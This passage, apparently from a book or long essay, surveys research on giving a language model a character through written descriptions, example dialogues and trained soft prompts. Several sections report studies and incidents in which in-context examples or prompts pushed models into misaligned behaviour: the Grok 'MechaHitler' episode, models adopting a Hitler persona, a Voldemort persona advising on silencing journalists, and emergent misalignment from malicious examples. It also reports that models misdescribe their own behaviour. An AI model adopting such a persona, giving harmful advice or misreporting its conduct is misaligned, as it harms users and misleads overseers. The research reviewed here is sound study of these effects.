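Two other comparisons in the same chapter also test the effect of length. When the researchers paired respondents' demographic facts with randomly chosen backstories, the distance on the food and medicine survey rose to 0.270, so several hundred extra words about the wrong person gave a worse result than the short biography's 0.254. Kang's headline gains, of up to 18% on this measure and 27% on consistency, correspond to this comparison of matched with random stories, not to the one with short profiles. The other comparison used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B. Its best result with a life story was 0.413, far worse than the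 base model's result with a few lines of facts.

A later chapter uses longer stories. The base model answers a series of oral-history questions, and a second model rejects any answer that contradicts an earlier one or drifts into computer code. The transcripts average about 2,500 tokens, compared with 470 for the earlier stories. The chapter tests the personas on questions that members of a group answer differently from outsiders, such as whether most Democrats would support violence to block Republican laws. This is a good test because a persona based only on the popular picture of a Democrat may answer like a Republican. Kang reports an 87% improvement in matching human responses on these questions and finds that both the length and the consistency of the transcripts contributed.

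Profiles in real products are often incomplete because people leave fields blank or withhold them. Choi's *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators* examines this problem in HumanLM, a system trained to predict how particular Reddit users will respond to strangers' moral dilemmas. Its predictions got substantially worse when only one of the five profile fields (demographics, interests, values, communication and statistics) was available. The remedy was to hide each field with a probability of 60% during training, so that examples contained two fields on average and only about 1% contained all five (0.4⁵). After this training, HumanLM scored 86% to 90% as high with any single field as it did with a full profile.

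The most useful single field was communication, which covers how the person talks. On its own it did nearly as well as the whole profile, which suggests that a developer with room for one more sentence about Maureen should use it to describe how she talks. Some of the other detail contributed little. When Choi deleted nine-tenths of the lines within the fields, the model trained on incomplete profiles kept 92% of its score, and even the one without that training kept 84%. Much of the score must come from the dilemma itself and from what Reddit users in general say about it. A simulator can cope well with missing facts by guessing what a typical person would say, which is sensible for forecasting but works poorly for a character meant to be a specific person.

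### What the character says about itself

The easiest way for a developer to check a description is to ask the character about it. If the developer asks Maureen whether she would tell a patient something he didn't want to hear, she will certainly say yes.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers to personality questionnaires match their behavior. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a persona built from keywords for either agreeableness or self-regulation, phrased in three different ways. The models filled in standard questionnaires and also did a task that should reflect the trait. For agreeableness, they answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers measured how often they switched. For self-regulation, they decided how many cards to turn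 over in a gambling game.

The researchers then tested whether the scores showed if a run had used the persona. The questionnaire scores showed this easily. The logistic regression coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was between 3.6 and 4.4, and at 3.6 each additional standard deviation multiplies the odds that the persona was present by about 37. For switching sides on the dilemmas, the coefficient was between −0.05 and 0.32, which multiplies the odds by at most 1.4. The self-regulation persona raised self-reported self-regulation (coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9) but had no significant effect on gambling. It also lowered self-reported agreeableness and openness, which it was not meant to change.

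The tasks may have been a poor match for the traits. An agreeable person can hold firm on a moral question, and even in people, broad personality traits seldom correlate with a specific behaviour at more than 0.2. To address this in *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) first tested their scenarios on people and kept the 11 in which human choices tracked the matching questionnaire scores. They then told 14 models to be either high or low in a trait, with targets of 4 and 2 on a five-point scale. A model that ignored the instruction would score the same both times and miss the targets by an average of at least one point. Averaged over the models, self-reports missed the targets by 0.44 points and decisions by 0.59. Decisions were further off than self-reports in 12 of the 14 models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-reports missed by 0.31 and decisions by 0.54.

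On this evidence, the description affects behaviour, though less than it affects questionnaire answers, and the title of Han and colleagues' paper is a little too strong. But the "decisions" here were numbers between 0 and 99, with a short explanation, in response to an imagined situation. The model was still only saying what its character would do, and the gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour may be wider when a model has to act.

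In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas that claim more of a behaviour also show more of it, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. They replaced broad trait questions with questions about the specific behaviour they would test. When models without a persona answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, their stated intentions on sycophancy correlated with their behaviour at 0.47. In separate conversations the correlation was −0.07, so the agreement had come from the models having their own answers in context. Giving each model 30 different character descriptions made the self-reports more consistent between conversations, but the correlation rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. The descriptions did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour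 in any of the 11 models.

Models are bad at reporting their own behaviour even without a persona. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about the habits of language models and found that their answers had an average correlation of 0.09 with what human raters saw. Models playing a described character have the same weakness. They may also state beliefs that they don't treat as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used classifiers to read the internal activations of models playing people from earlier eras. Prompting did not make the models represent modern facts as less true, even when the character would have denied them.

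Part of the gap between a model's self-reported personality and its decisions seems to arise because the model fails to connect the description with the situation. Yang and colleagues had models first state their personality, then say which traits the situation involved, and then plan a consistent action. This reduced the gap by 21% on average. On the seven models where they tried both methods, simply reminding the model of its persona reduced the gap about four-fifths as much.

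### Would a longer description solve it?

A longer description would solve some of this problem. A sentence can specify whether Maureen smokes or has children, and anyone who sees the model get such a fact wrong can add another. Extra details also reduce stereotyping when the stereotype wouldn't predict them. For example, if the description says that a half-French woman grew up over a chip shop and can't stand wine, the model is unlikely to have her bring up cheese.

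But each new sentence is made of words, which the model interprets based on how they are used in the training text. In July 2025, a version of xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. The system prompt told it to be "maximally based", and "based" is a term of praise mostly in right-wing internet culture. Guive reproduced the behaviour in a base model using the published part of the prompt and some sample dialogues, which he adapted from replies to a request by Elon Musk for "divisive facts". The dialogues may have influenced the model more than the adjective did. Still, the published lines don't mention Hitler, and someone reading them literally would have expected a frank and sceptical assistant. Milder phrases are also associated with particular groups of people. Guive points out that people who write "human flourishing" differ from people who write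 "the improvement of mankind", and a model can pick up the difference.

Adding clauses to a description doesn't remove the need to interpret it. Suppose a developer describes a character, Maureen, as telling people the truth because she cares what happens to them, and a man with a bad scan result says he would rather not know. The developer can add "unless they don't want to hear it", but the model then has to judge whether a man who jokes about his scan wants to hear it. A clause about jokes will have its own borderline cases. These cases become rarer and odder as the description grows, so the added clauses do help, but the model's training still determines how it handles each one.

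Longer descriptions also cause problems. If a chat model tries to display whatever the prompt mentions, a longer prompt gives it more to display. Contradictions also become more likely, so Kang needed a second model to catch narrators who said they were born and raised in California and later said they had lived all their lives in another state.

When a long description works, the facts in it may be only part of the reason, because it can also show how the character talks. The passage about the roses tells the reader that the narrator was poor, but it also shows that the narrator talks in plain sentences with no self-pity. Guive's second prompt contained an entire story, which presumably included the half-French woman's own lines. Neither he nor Kang tested the facts and the voice separately.

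## Example dialogue

A developer can also show the model how Maureen talks instead of describing her. The prompt contains a few questions with her replies, followed by the user's question in the same layout, and the model continues the pattern. Askell and colleagues' fourteen helpful conversations worked this way. This is an example of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or a manner from examples in its context while its weights stay the same.

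The ability to follow a pattern from examples in the prompt was a surprise, because nobody had trained models to have it. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had only learned to predict text. When a prompt listed "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ended with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability as the next word.

### Hidden causes

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, traced in-context learning to the hidden causes that persist from one sentence to the next in ordinary documents, such as genre, subject and author. A short biography usually goes from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that recognises a biography early can predict the rest better. The examples in a prompt also share a hidden cause, and the model can infer it in the same way, even though real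 documents hardly ever jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), this was the first paper to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference.

The rule is the same as for descriptions, but with a separate factor for each of the examples *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

P(c | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(c) × P(x₁ | c) × … × P(xₙ | c)

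The left side is the posterior, the probability of the cause *c* after the model has read the examples. P(c) is the prior, and the remaining factors are the likelihood. When the examples are dialogue, the speaker is the most important cause.

Xie and colleagues proved that this works in an idealised setting, where a random process with hidden states generates all the text and the model has learned that process perfectly. As the number of examples grows, the model's predictions become as good as they would be if the true cause were given. The proof requires a condition called distinguishability, which means that an average example favours the true cause over every other one by more than the confusion added by the prompt's unnatural layout. They also trained small models on synthetic text of this kind. These models learned from examples in context, and the hidden causes in the training text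 were crucial to that ability.

### Two blunt nurses

Suppose a model assigns probability to only three speakers: a blunt, kind nurse (the Maureen the developer wants), a blunt, cruel nurse, and the default assistant. Each nurse has a prior of 0.05, and the assistant has 0.90. In the developer's first example, someone asks whether antibiotics will clear up a cold, and Maureen replies, "No. It's a virus. Go to bed." A reply this blunt has a probability of 0.8 under either nurse and 0.1 under the assistant.

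Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.04, 0.04 and 0.09, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.17, gives the posterior. The same calculation applies to each further blunt reply.

| Blunt replies so far | Kind nurse | Cruel nurse | Default assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

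Three examples nearly rule out the assistant, but adding more would never distinguish the nurses from one another. The nurses would give these replies equally often, so they fail the distinguishability condition.

Now the developer adds a different exchange. A woman asks whether she should have spotted her mother's stroke sooner, and Maureen says, "No. You rang the minute you knew. Now go and eat something." If this reply has a probability of 0.6 under the kind nurse and 0.05 under the cruel one, the odds in favor of the kind nurse rise from even to 12 to 1. A second reply with the same probabilities would raise them to 144 to 1.

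A character's most typical lines can be poor examples because an unwanted character might say them too. Maureen's typical lines are blunt, but so are a cruel nurse's. It is better to pick exchanges in which the unwanted characters would have said something else.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, tested the same point with arithmetic. The hidden cause was addition, subtraction or multiplication, using remainders after division by 17. The example "0 and 0 give 0" fits all three, so repeating it adds no evidence. They trained small models to identify the operation from a mix of such examples and others for which the operations give different results. With eight examples, the models' average error was 6% when every example was informative and 45% when only a quarter were.

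Tong and colleagues found something similar when a large Qwen model had to match countries with sports. Accuracy fell from 27% with two examples to 20% with eight when several rules could explain the examples, but rose from 42% to 60% when the examples pointed to one rule. Examples that pointed to one rule also worked better when the model matched companies with people, but going from two to eight didn't help with either kind.

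Choi and Li (2024), in *Beyond Helpfulness and Harmlessness*, used a likelihood ratio to choose examples of a target persona. With these examples, Llama 2 showed the persona 88.1% of the time, up from 65.5% without examples. Arbitrary examples of the persona would presumably have helped too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the selection method.

### Goodman's riddle

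Careful choice of examples only rules out the characters that the developer has thought of. Any finite sample fits many rules, a problem the philosopher Nelson Goodman described in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the evidence up to then supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second implies that emeralds first examined later will be blue.

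Maureen's exemplars also fit a woman who is kind about illness and vicious about gardening. Adding an exemplar about roses would rule her out, but not a woman who is vicious about money. Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it to make predictions, while "grue" is not. In the Bayesian account, the prior plays the role of entrenchment. Few people in the training text are kind about illness and vicious about gardening, so a model gives such a woman very little weight, and five exemplars may be enough in practice. But as with descriptions, this relies on the model's training to fill in what the specification left open.

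### A birthplace and a favourite composer

The prior can also favour a much broader character than the examples show. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, filled the context with questions and answers from Adolf Hitler's biography. The answers covered details such as his birthplace, his daily habits and the music he liked, and each was harmless on its own and not enough to identify him. The researchers then asked the model who it was. In separate conversations, they asked it unrelated questions, and another model scored its answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning how harmless and well-meaning they were.

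Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler at around six facts and nearly always did so by fifteen. With 32 facts, its alignment score fell to between 20 and 30, although a comparison elsewhere in the same post gives about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, many with little connection to Hitler's views, its score fell from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler about 90% of the time, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80. Qwen3 Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B followed the same pattern but needed more facts.

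Bayes' rule explains why the change is so sudden. Suppose the odds that the character is Hitler start at one to a million, and each fact is ten times as probable if the character is Hitler as if it is someone else. After four facts the odds are one to a hundred, after six they are even, and after eight they are a hundred to one. The rule also explains why the model goes beyond the facts and adopts Hitler's opinions. An assistant with Hitler's birthplace, habits and musical taste but none of his opinions would fit the context just as well, but such a character hardly ever occurs in text.

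Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or old bird names produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues think this is because such lists don't point to any well-known character. But retraining on old bird names did make a model answer as though it were the nineteenth century, so some models can adopt that persona. Ninety names in a prompt may have been too little evidence.

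It is also unclear what a model infers from such a context. When a reader tried to repeat the experiment, Llama's responses sometimes included a remark that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. The researchers replied that they had seen this too, and that personas produced by examples are largely role-play, in which the model infers that the user wants a character and identifies which one. On this reading, the examples act as an implicit instruction as well as evidence, much as descriptions do in chat models.

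A model can infer from examples who a character is without necessarily adopting his values. Berczi, Kim and colleagues found in *Personascope* (2026) that GPT-4.1, given 32 examples of Lord Voldemort, introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. With a two-sentence system prompt, it still called itself Voldemort and gave the advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed when given the examples. The alarming scores for Llama may therefore not carry over to models with different safety training.

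*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect, that narrow examples in context can produce broadly misaligned models. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave four models eight openly malicious answers as examples, then asked them ordinary questions from a public chat site. The replies scored 17 out of 100 for harmfulness on average, compared with 50 when a system prompt told the models to be evil. Models retrained on insecure code instead scored 28, but their harmful replies were mostly to questions whose internal representations were close to those of the training data. With examples, harmfulness did not fall with distance in this way, and in two of the four models it tended to rise. Li and colleagues conclude that retraining does not simply install an evil persona. Their results with examples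 suggest that a few bad replies on one subject in an example dialogue can affect a model's replies on any other.

Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, used examples with almost no meaningful content. He had a model give dangerous advice in persona and then answer yes or no to nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies if magnets learned origami. He put the questions that best revealed the persona, with their answers, into a fresh context. Mistral Small 24B then gave more weight to unsafe advice than it did after the same questions with random answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave mixed results. The effect reversed in Mistral when he removed the original persona prompt while collecting the answers, and nobody has explained why. If the main result holds up, examples can carry information about a character that a person reading them would not notice.

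### What comes with the voice

A developer can write in a short description that Maureen is blunt, but can't easily convey her rhythm that way. In the exemplars she answers first and explains afterwards, rarely uses a sentence of more than ten words, and says "ring" where the assistant would say "contact". A developer would have to notice these habits before listing them, whereas a model picks them up directly from the exemplars, because every word of a reply is evidence about the speaker. The other person's words help too. Xie and colleagues showed that longer examples reduce the expected error even when the examples can't fully separate the possible causes, partly because the questions also carry information.

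Example dialogue can also show what a character does when two of her values conflict. Maureen's description left open what she would say to the man who would rather not know his scan result. An example can have her say, "I'll not tell you till you ask. But you're seeing the surgeon on Tuesday, and I'm driving." She agrees to keep the result from him but insists that he get treatment, and a model given this example should handle similar cases the same way. The example leaves open what she would do if he refused to go.

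There is little direct evidence on how much of a character's voice a model picks up from example dialogue. The success guive had with a whole story in the prompt may have come from the story's facts as much as from its voice.

The exemplars don't indicate which of their features the developer cares about. If all five questions are medical and no reply is longer than twenty words, the exemplars also fit a woman who brings every subject back to health, or one who keeps even a recipe to twenty words. The remedy, on the Bayesian account, is to vary the features that shouldn't be fixed, for instance by including a long reply, a question about roses and a question to which the answer is yes.

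Examples convey their format even when their content is wrong. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) cites a finding by Min and colleagues that examples improve a model's performance even with corrupted labels. Berczi and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then tried to undo the effect with examples of an ordinary assistant answering as an AI. In lightly retrained versions, the first four to eight examples instead made the model identify as Hitler more often. The researchers think the question-and-answer layout resembled the retraining data and at first affected the model more than the content of the answers did.

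Exemplars can also contradict a description. Tong and colleagues theorise that an instruction pulls the model towards the wrong task by a fixed amount, while the evidence from examples keeps growing, so under certain conditions enough examples will override the instruction. They gave two Qwen models addition problems written with a multiplication sign. The models' confidence in the correct digits recovered as examples accumulated if every example had the same wrong sign, but stayed low and unstable if the signs varied. By analogy, a system message that calls Maureen "savage" should matter less with each tender exemplar, though its effect may fade more slowly in a chat model that treats the word as an order.

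### Do real models follow Bayes' rule?

The calculation with the nurses describes an ideal predictor. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Xie and colleagues' proof depends on specific assumptions and doesn't show that a model performs Bayesian inference on every prompt.

One objection to the Bayesian account is that shuffling Maureen's exemplars often changes a real model's prediction. If their order carries no meaning, shuffling them shouldn't change the posterior, because the likelihood is a product. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested another requirement, the martingale property. If a Bayesian gives the next coin toss a 70% chance of heads, its forecasts for the toss after that must also average 70%, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome of the next toss. The language models violated this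 requirement, and Falck and colleagues concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis was false.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept these violations but ask how much worse they make a model's predictions. After 256 random zeros and ones, and with 1% of uniform guessing mixed into its predictions, Qwen2.5 7B was 0.02 bits per symbol worse than the exact Bayesian answer, and the 14-billion-parameter version was 0.011 bits worse. Those gaps are very small, but coin tosses are much simpler than conversation, and the same comparison can't be made for five exchanges with a nurse because nobody can compute the correct posterior over speakers.

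Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally break Bayes' rule when they state their updated probabilities, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code. This is little evidence about exemplars, which affect a reply by changing the probabilities of its words, whether or not the model could report the update.

Evidence may also add up more slowly than the formula implies. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) models examples and steering together, and gets a close fit to three small models by giving each further example less weight. An ideal Bayesian would do the same if the examples carried overlapping information, since we learn less about Maureen from five replies she gave on one bad-tempered afternoon than from five she gave in different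 years.

A model may imitate some features of example dialogue without inferring anything about the speaker. Models contain circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. If all of Maureen's replies in the prompt begin with "No", a model could begin the next one with "No" by copying, without inferring anything about nurses. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), an experiment on learning graphs in context, favours an account in which copying and the inference of hidden structure work together. The question whose answer is yes also helps to detect copying, because a model that still answers "No" as Maureen is probably copying.

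The Bayesian account also doesn't specify which characters a model assigns probability to. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism while defending the general approach, and adds that free text is hard to model because passages vary enormously in how much evidence they provide. The example above used three candidates to keep the table small. A real model may represent thousands, or a continuous range of temperaments, and a developer can't look up the prior probability of a cruel nurse to calculate how many examples are needed to rule that character out.

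## Learned soft prompts

A developer who has several hundred of Maureen's replies can use all of them, rather than picking the best five, by having a computer search for the input that makes them as probable as possible. Searching over words is hard because a word can't be changed slightly, so the computer searches over sequences of vectors of the right width instead. It can calculate how a tiny change to each number in the vectors would affect the probability of the replies, and the sequence it finds is called a soft prompt.

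### The training loop

With a soft prompt *z* of *k* vectors in front of the embeddings of the user's message *x*, a model with frozen weights θ gives some probability to Maureen's reply *y*. Training looks for the *z* that minimises the loss

L(z) = − Σ log P_θ(y | z, x)

where the sum covers every pair of message and reply in the data. The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so each token adds its own amount to the loss. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.02 as Maureen's first word, that token adds 3.9. At a probability of 0.5 it would add only 0.7.

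The loop runs as follows.

1. Fill the *k* vectors with starting values, either random numbers or the embeddings of ordinary words.
2. Take a few exchanges from the data, put *z* in front of each message and run the model.
3. Read off the probability of each token in Maureen's replies and add up the negative logarithms. The tokens of the user's message don't count.
4. Work backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change if each number in *z* rose slightly. This is backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network.
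5. Move every number in *z* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and leave the weights alone.
6. Repeat for thousands of steps, and stop when the loss on some held-back replies no longer falls.

A soft prompt of twenty vectors adds 81,920 trained numbers to a model with eight billion frozen weights, or about one for every 98,000.

### At the input or at every layer

The loop above is prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced as a simpler form of an earlier method. That method was prefix tuning, from Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*. In prompt tuning, the optimiser chooses only the input vectors, and the model computes the activations above them in the normal way. In prefix tuning, the optimiser also chooses what later tokens find at those positions in every layer. If a model has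 32 layers and each stores a key and a value of width 4,096 per position, a prefix of 20 positions contains 5,242,880 numbers, 64 times as many as the soft prompt. (Many recent models use narrower keys and values, which lowers the figure.)

The prefix's extra numbers helped when models were small. Li and Liang had GPT-2 turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences, and measured the overlap with sentences that people had written. The prefix scored 69.7, while ten vectors at the input alone scored 62.2. Lester and colleagues found that tuning the input alone catches up with retraining the whole model as models grow. In a model with 11 billion weights, the two did equally well on a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Neither paper dealt with characters.

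Making the prompt longer soon stops helping. Lester and colleagues saw only marginal gains beyond 20 vectors, and Li and Liang found that the longest prefixes fitted the training data better but did slightly worse on new data. The starting values matter most when there are few training examples. In that case, starting from real words worked better than starting from random numbers, even when the words were irrelevant to the task, such as "elephant".

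### Cheeseburgers and war documentaries

Kasahara, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *Building a Personalized Dialogue System with Prompt-Tuning*, applied the method to characters. They took three personas from a public collection of dialogues in which each speaker played a persona described in about five sentences. One was a retired gym teacher who volunteers at a soup kitchen and likes cheeseburgers and war documentaries. Each persona came with 166 to 185 exchanges, and they kept a tenth of these for testing. They added an equal number of short exchanges unrelated to the persona so that the character could also make small talk. The soft prompt's 200 vectors started as the embeddings of the persona's sentences, repeated to fill all 200.

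Raters judged 50 replies by GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on a scale from 1 (contradicts the persona) through 3 (irrelevant to it) to 5 (in line with it). Nineteen replies averaged 4 or more, 29 fell between 3 and 4, and two fell below 3. So the replies rarely contradicted the gym teacher persona, but most didn't make it very recognisable either. The researchers also compared soft prompts with retraining on a smaller model, GPT-2 XL. Two of the 50 replies reached 4 or above with soft prompts and twelve did with retraining, although soft prompts did better on general small talk. The researchers didn't test the obvious alternative of giving the frozen model the five sentences as text.

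A soft prompt trained this way serves one character, so each new character needs its own training. Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, instead trained a single small network that produces a prefix for anyone. They took 18,339 Americans' answers to survey questions and gave each person 16 numbers, chosen so that people with similar opinions got similar numbers. They then trained the network to turn each person's numbers into a prefix that makes the frozen model choose the answers that person chose.

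With learned prefixes, GPT-J predicted 61.8% of a person's other answers correctly, compared with 39.3% when the prompt instead contained five of the person's answers to related questions and 31.9% when it contained demographic facts. This comparison favors the prefixes, because the network was trained on the survey, while the written prompts involved no such training. Accuracy was still 55.6% when the network received the average numbers for the person's political party, so most of the gain came from something other than knowledge of the individual. Prefixes at every layer were 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points more accurate than vectors at the input alone, depending on the model.

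### FATE-5: from five scores to a soft prompt

*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) replaces the survey answers with five scores from 0 to 100, one for each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Maureen might score 35 for agreeableness and 80 for conscientiousness. An encoder, a small two-layer network, turns the five scores into 64 vectors, which go in front of the conversation. The same encoder covers every combination of scores, including those that never occurred in training.

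One of the two parts of the encoder's training signal is the usual loss on dialogue, computed on about 46,000 examples. About 30,000 of these come from artificial speakers instructed to be high or low in one trait, and 16,000 are Reddit comments by people whose trait scores are known.

The second part is a loss on questionnaires. Nobody has real answers from a person who scores 35 for agreeableness and 80 for everything else, so the researchers worked out the answers from the scoring rules. If the target for extraversion is 75, the right answer to "I am talkative" on a five-point scale is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, and the right answer to "I am quiet" is 2. Training makes the model more likely to give the right digit for each item.

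Besides the soft prompt, the complete system includes a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the model's weights. A second training stage adds it because the encoder made conversation less natural. The model generated five candidate lines for each of 200 random profiles. Another model scored how natural each line was and predicted the speaker's traits, and training then favoured the best line over the worst.

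Cho and colleagues compared FATE-5 with four other methods on three models of 8 to 13 billion weights. One method states the trait scores in a written prompt, and another adds steering vectors to the activations. PsychAdapter trains a network to produce vectors for the middle layers, and DPG trains one to produce small changes to the weights. To test intermediate levels, they moved one trait from 0 to 100 while keeping the others at 50, and gave the model two questionnaires not used in its training. They also measured the typical error over 25 random profiles. In a separate test, 59 people read ten-turn conversations between two speakers with different random profiles, judged which speaker had more of a trait, and rated how natural the conversation was.

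| Method | Correlation of target and measured score | Typical error, in points | People identify the right speaker | Naturalness, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in a written prompt | 0.65 to 0.93 | 18.0 to 25.4 | 73.3% | 74.4 |
| Steering vectors | 0.45 to 0.78 | 26.8 to 28.8 | 78.5% | 20.2 |
| PsychAdapter | 0.36 to 0.67 | 27.3 to 39.8 | 71.2% | 53.6 |
| DPG | 0.48 to 0.74 | 28.5 to 30.8 | 69.9% | 66.2 |
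| FATE-5 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 8.9 to 12.4 | 78.7% | 67.8 |

The ranges cover all three models, but human raters assessed only Llama 3 8B. A system that scored 50 whatever the target would have an error of 28.9, and three of the baselines did little better than that on the questionnaires. FATE-5 came within about ten points of the target, close enough to distinguish a score of 35 from one of 60.

But only FATE-5 had been trained on questionnaires. The test items were new, but one of the two test questionnaires is a revised version of one used in training. Questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to behaviour, as the studies of written descriptions showed. With the steering vectors, the mismatch went the other way, and people could easily recognise the traits in conversation even though the questionnaire scores were far from the target.

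The conversation test doesn't show whether FATE-5 can produce intermediate levels of a trait, for example whether a Maureen with 35 for agreeableness talks differently from one with 50. The test only measures which of two speakers has more of a trait, and two random scores differ by 33 points on average, so FATE-5 could pass with just three settings (low, middle and high). The five-point lead over the written prompt is also weak evidence, because there were only ten conversations per method.

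To test how much of the result is due to the soft prompt, Cho and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and had three language models judge the conversations generated with Llama 3 8B.

| Version | Right speaker identified | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Full FATE-5 | 75.3% | 43.0 |
| Soft prompt without the adapter | 71.3% | 37.5 |
| Written scores without the adapter | 69.0% | 46.2 |
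| Full system, trained without questionnaires | 51.3% | 34.2 |

On its own, the soft prompt expressed the traits about as clearly as a written prompt that described each score with a few adjectives, but it sounded less natural. That written prompt did better than the one in the main comparison, which got 63.7%, so the wording of the written prompt mattered more than the choice between a written prompt and a soft prompt.

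The last row is the most surprising because its result is close to the 50% that guessing would give. Even after the soft prompt was trained on 46,000 examples of dialogue, judges could hardly tell which speaker was meant to have more of the trait. PsychAdapter, trained on the same dialogues and also without questionnaires, reached 77.0%. The adapter stage may have lowered the soft prompt's figure, since it cut the written prompt's from 69.0% to 60.0%, but it can hardly explain the whole gap between the soft prompt and PsychAdapter.

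A likely reason is that the loss counts every word. Few of the words in a Reddit comment depend on how agreeable its writer is, so an optimiser can reduce the loss more by making the model write like Reddit in general. *Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026), which learns a vector for each person from their posts, had to add a term to the loss to rule out one generic prefix that ignores the person. A questionnaire answer given as a digit, by contrast, depends almost entirely on the trait.

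### Two soft prompts with the same loss

For a large enough set of exchanges, the average loss per reply is approximately

average over training situations *s* of [ H(c\*(s)) + KL(c\*(s) ‖ c_z(s)) ]

H is the unpredictability of Maureen's own replies, which no soft prompt can change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution of replies is from hers, and is zero only when they are the same. So training pushes the model towards Maureen in each situation in proportion to how often it occurs in the data, and gives no weight to situations that don't occur there.

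Suppose all of Maureen's 500 training replies answer someone's first question about their health. Two training runs with different starting values produce soft prompts A and B with equal loss.

| Message | Soft prompt A | Soft prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| "It's gone red and hot. Can it wait till Monday?" | "No. Get it seen today." | "No. Get it seen today." |
| "My brother-in-law's a paramedic and he says it's fine." | "Has he looked at it? Then go today." | "Fair enough. He'd know." |

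Nobody argues with Maureen in the data, so the loss gives no basis for choosing A over B. Testing on held-back replies won't help if they come from the same collection. As with exemplars, the developer would have to think of adding exchanges in which people argue with her.

The data leave plenty of room for such differences. If the 500 replies have 20 tokens each, the loss depends on *z* only through the probabilities of those 10,000 tokens. Since *z* has 81,920 numbers, it can be changed slightly in at least 71,920 independent directions without changing any of those probabilities, to a first approximation. Many of these changes may have no effect on any reply, but the data can't rule out the ones that do.

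Repeated training runs show the effect, though for a task and not a character. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts to answer questions about Wikipedia articles. The runs scored almost the same on that task, averaging 94.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but on questions from school textbooks they averaged 66.8 with a standard deviation of 2.9. Retraining the whole model gave lower and more variable scores on the textbook questions, averaging 54.3 with a standard deviation of 3.7. Soft prompts leave the weights frozen, which seems to preserve more of what the model could already do. Nobody has published the corresponding test for FATE-5, whose runs all used a single random seed.

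Example dialogue also leaves open how the character would behave in the argument with the brother-in-law, but the model infers this from the sort of speaker who would write such replies. Training a soft prompt can produce any vectors that make the training replies probable, even if they don't represent a plausible speaker. They might work like a description of a blunt nurse or like an instruction to begin with "No" and mention a doctor. Kasahara and colleagues started from the embeddings of a written description, which may make description-like vectors more likely, but they didn't compare different starting points.

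### When words fall short

The main reason to use soft prompts is that some behavior is hard to produce with written instructions. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took pairs of models, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning on a skill, and trained a soft prompt to make the earlier model imitate the later one. In one pair, the soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' distributions, measured by KL divergence, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions with the same intent closed at most 2.1%.

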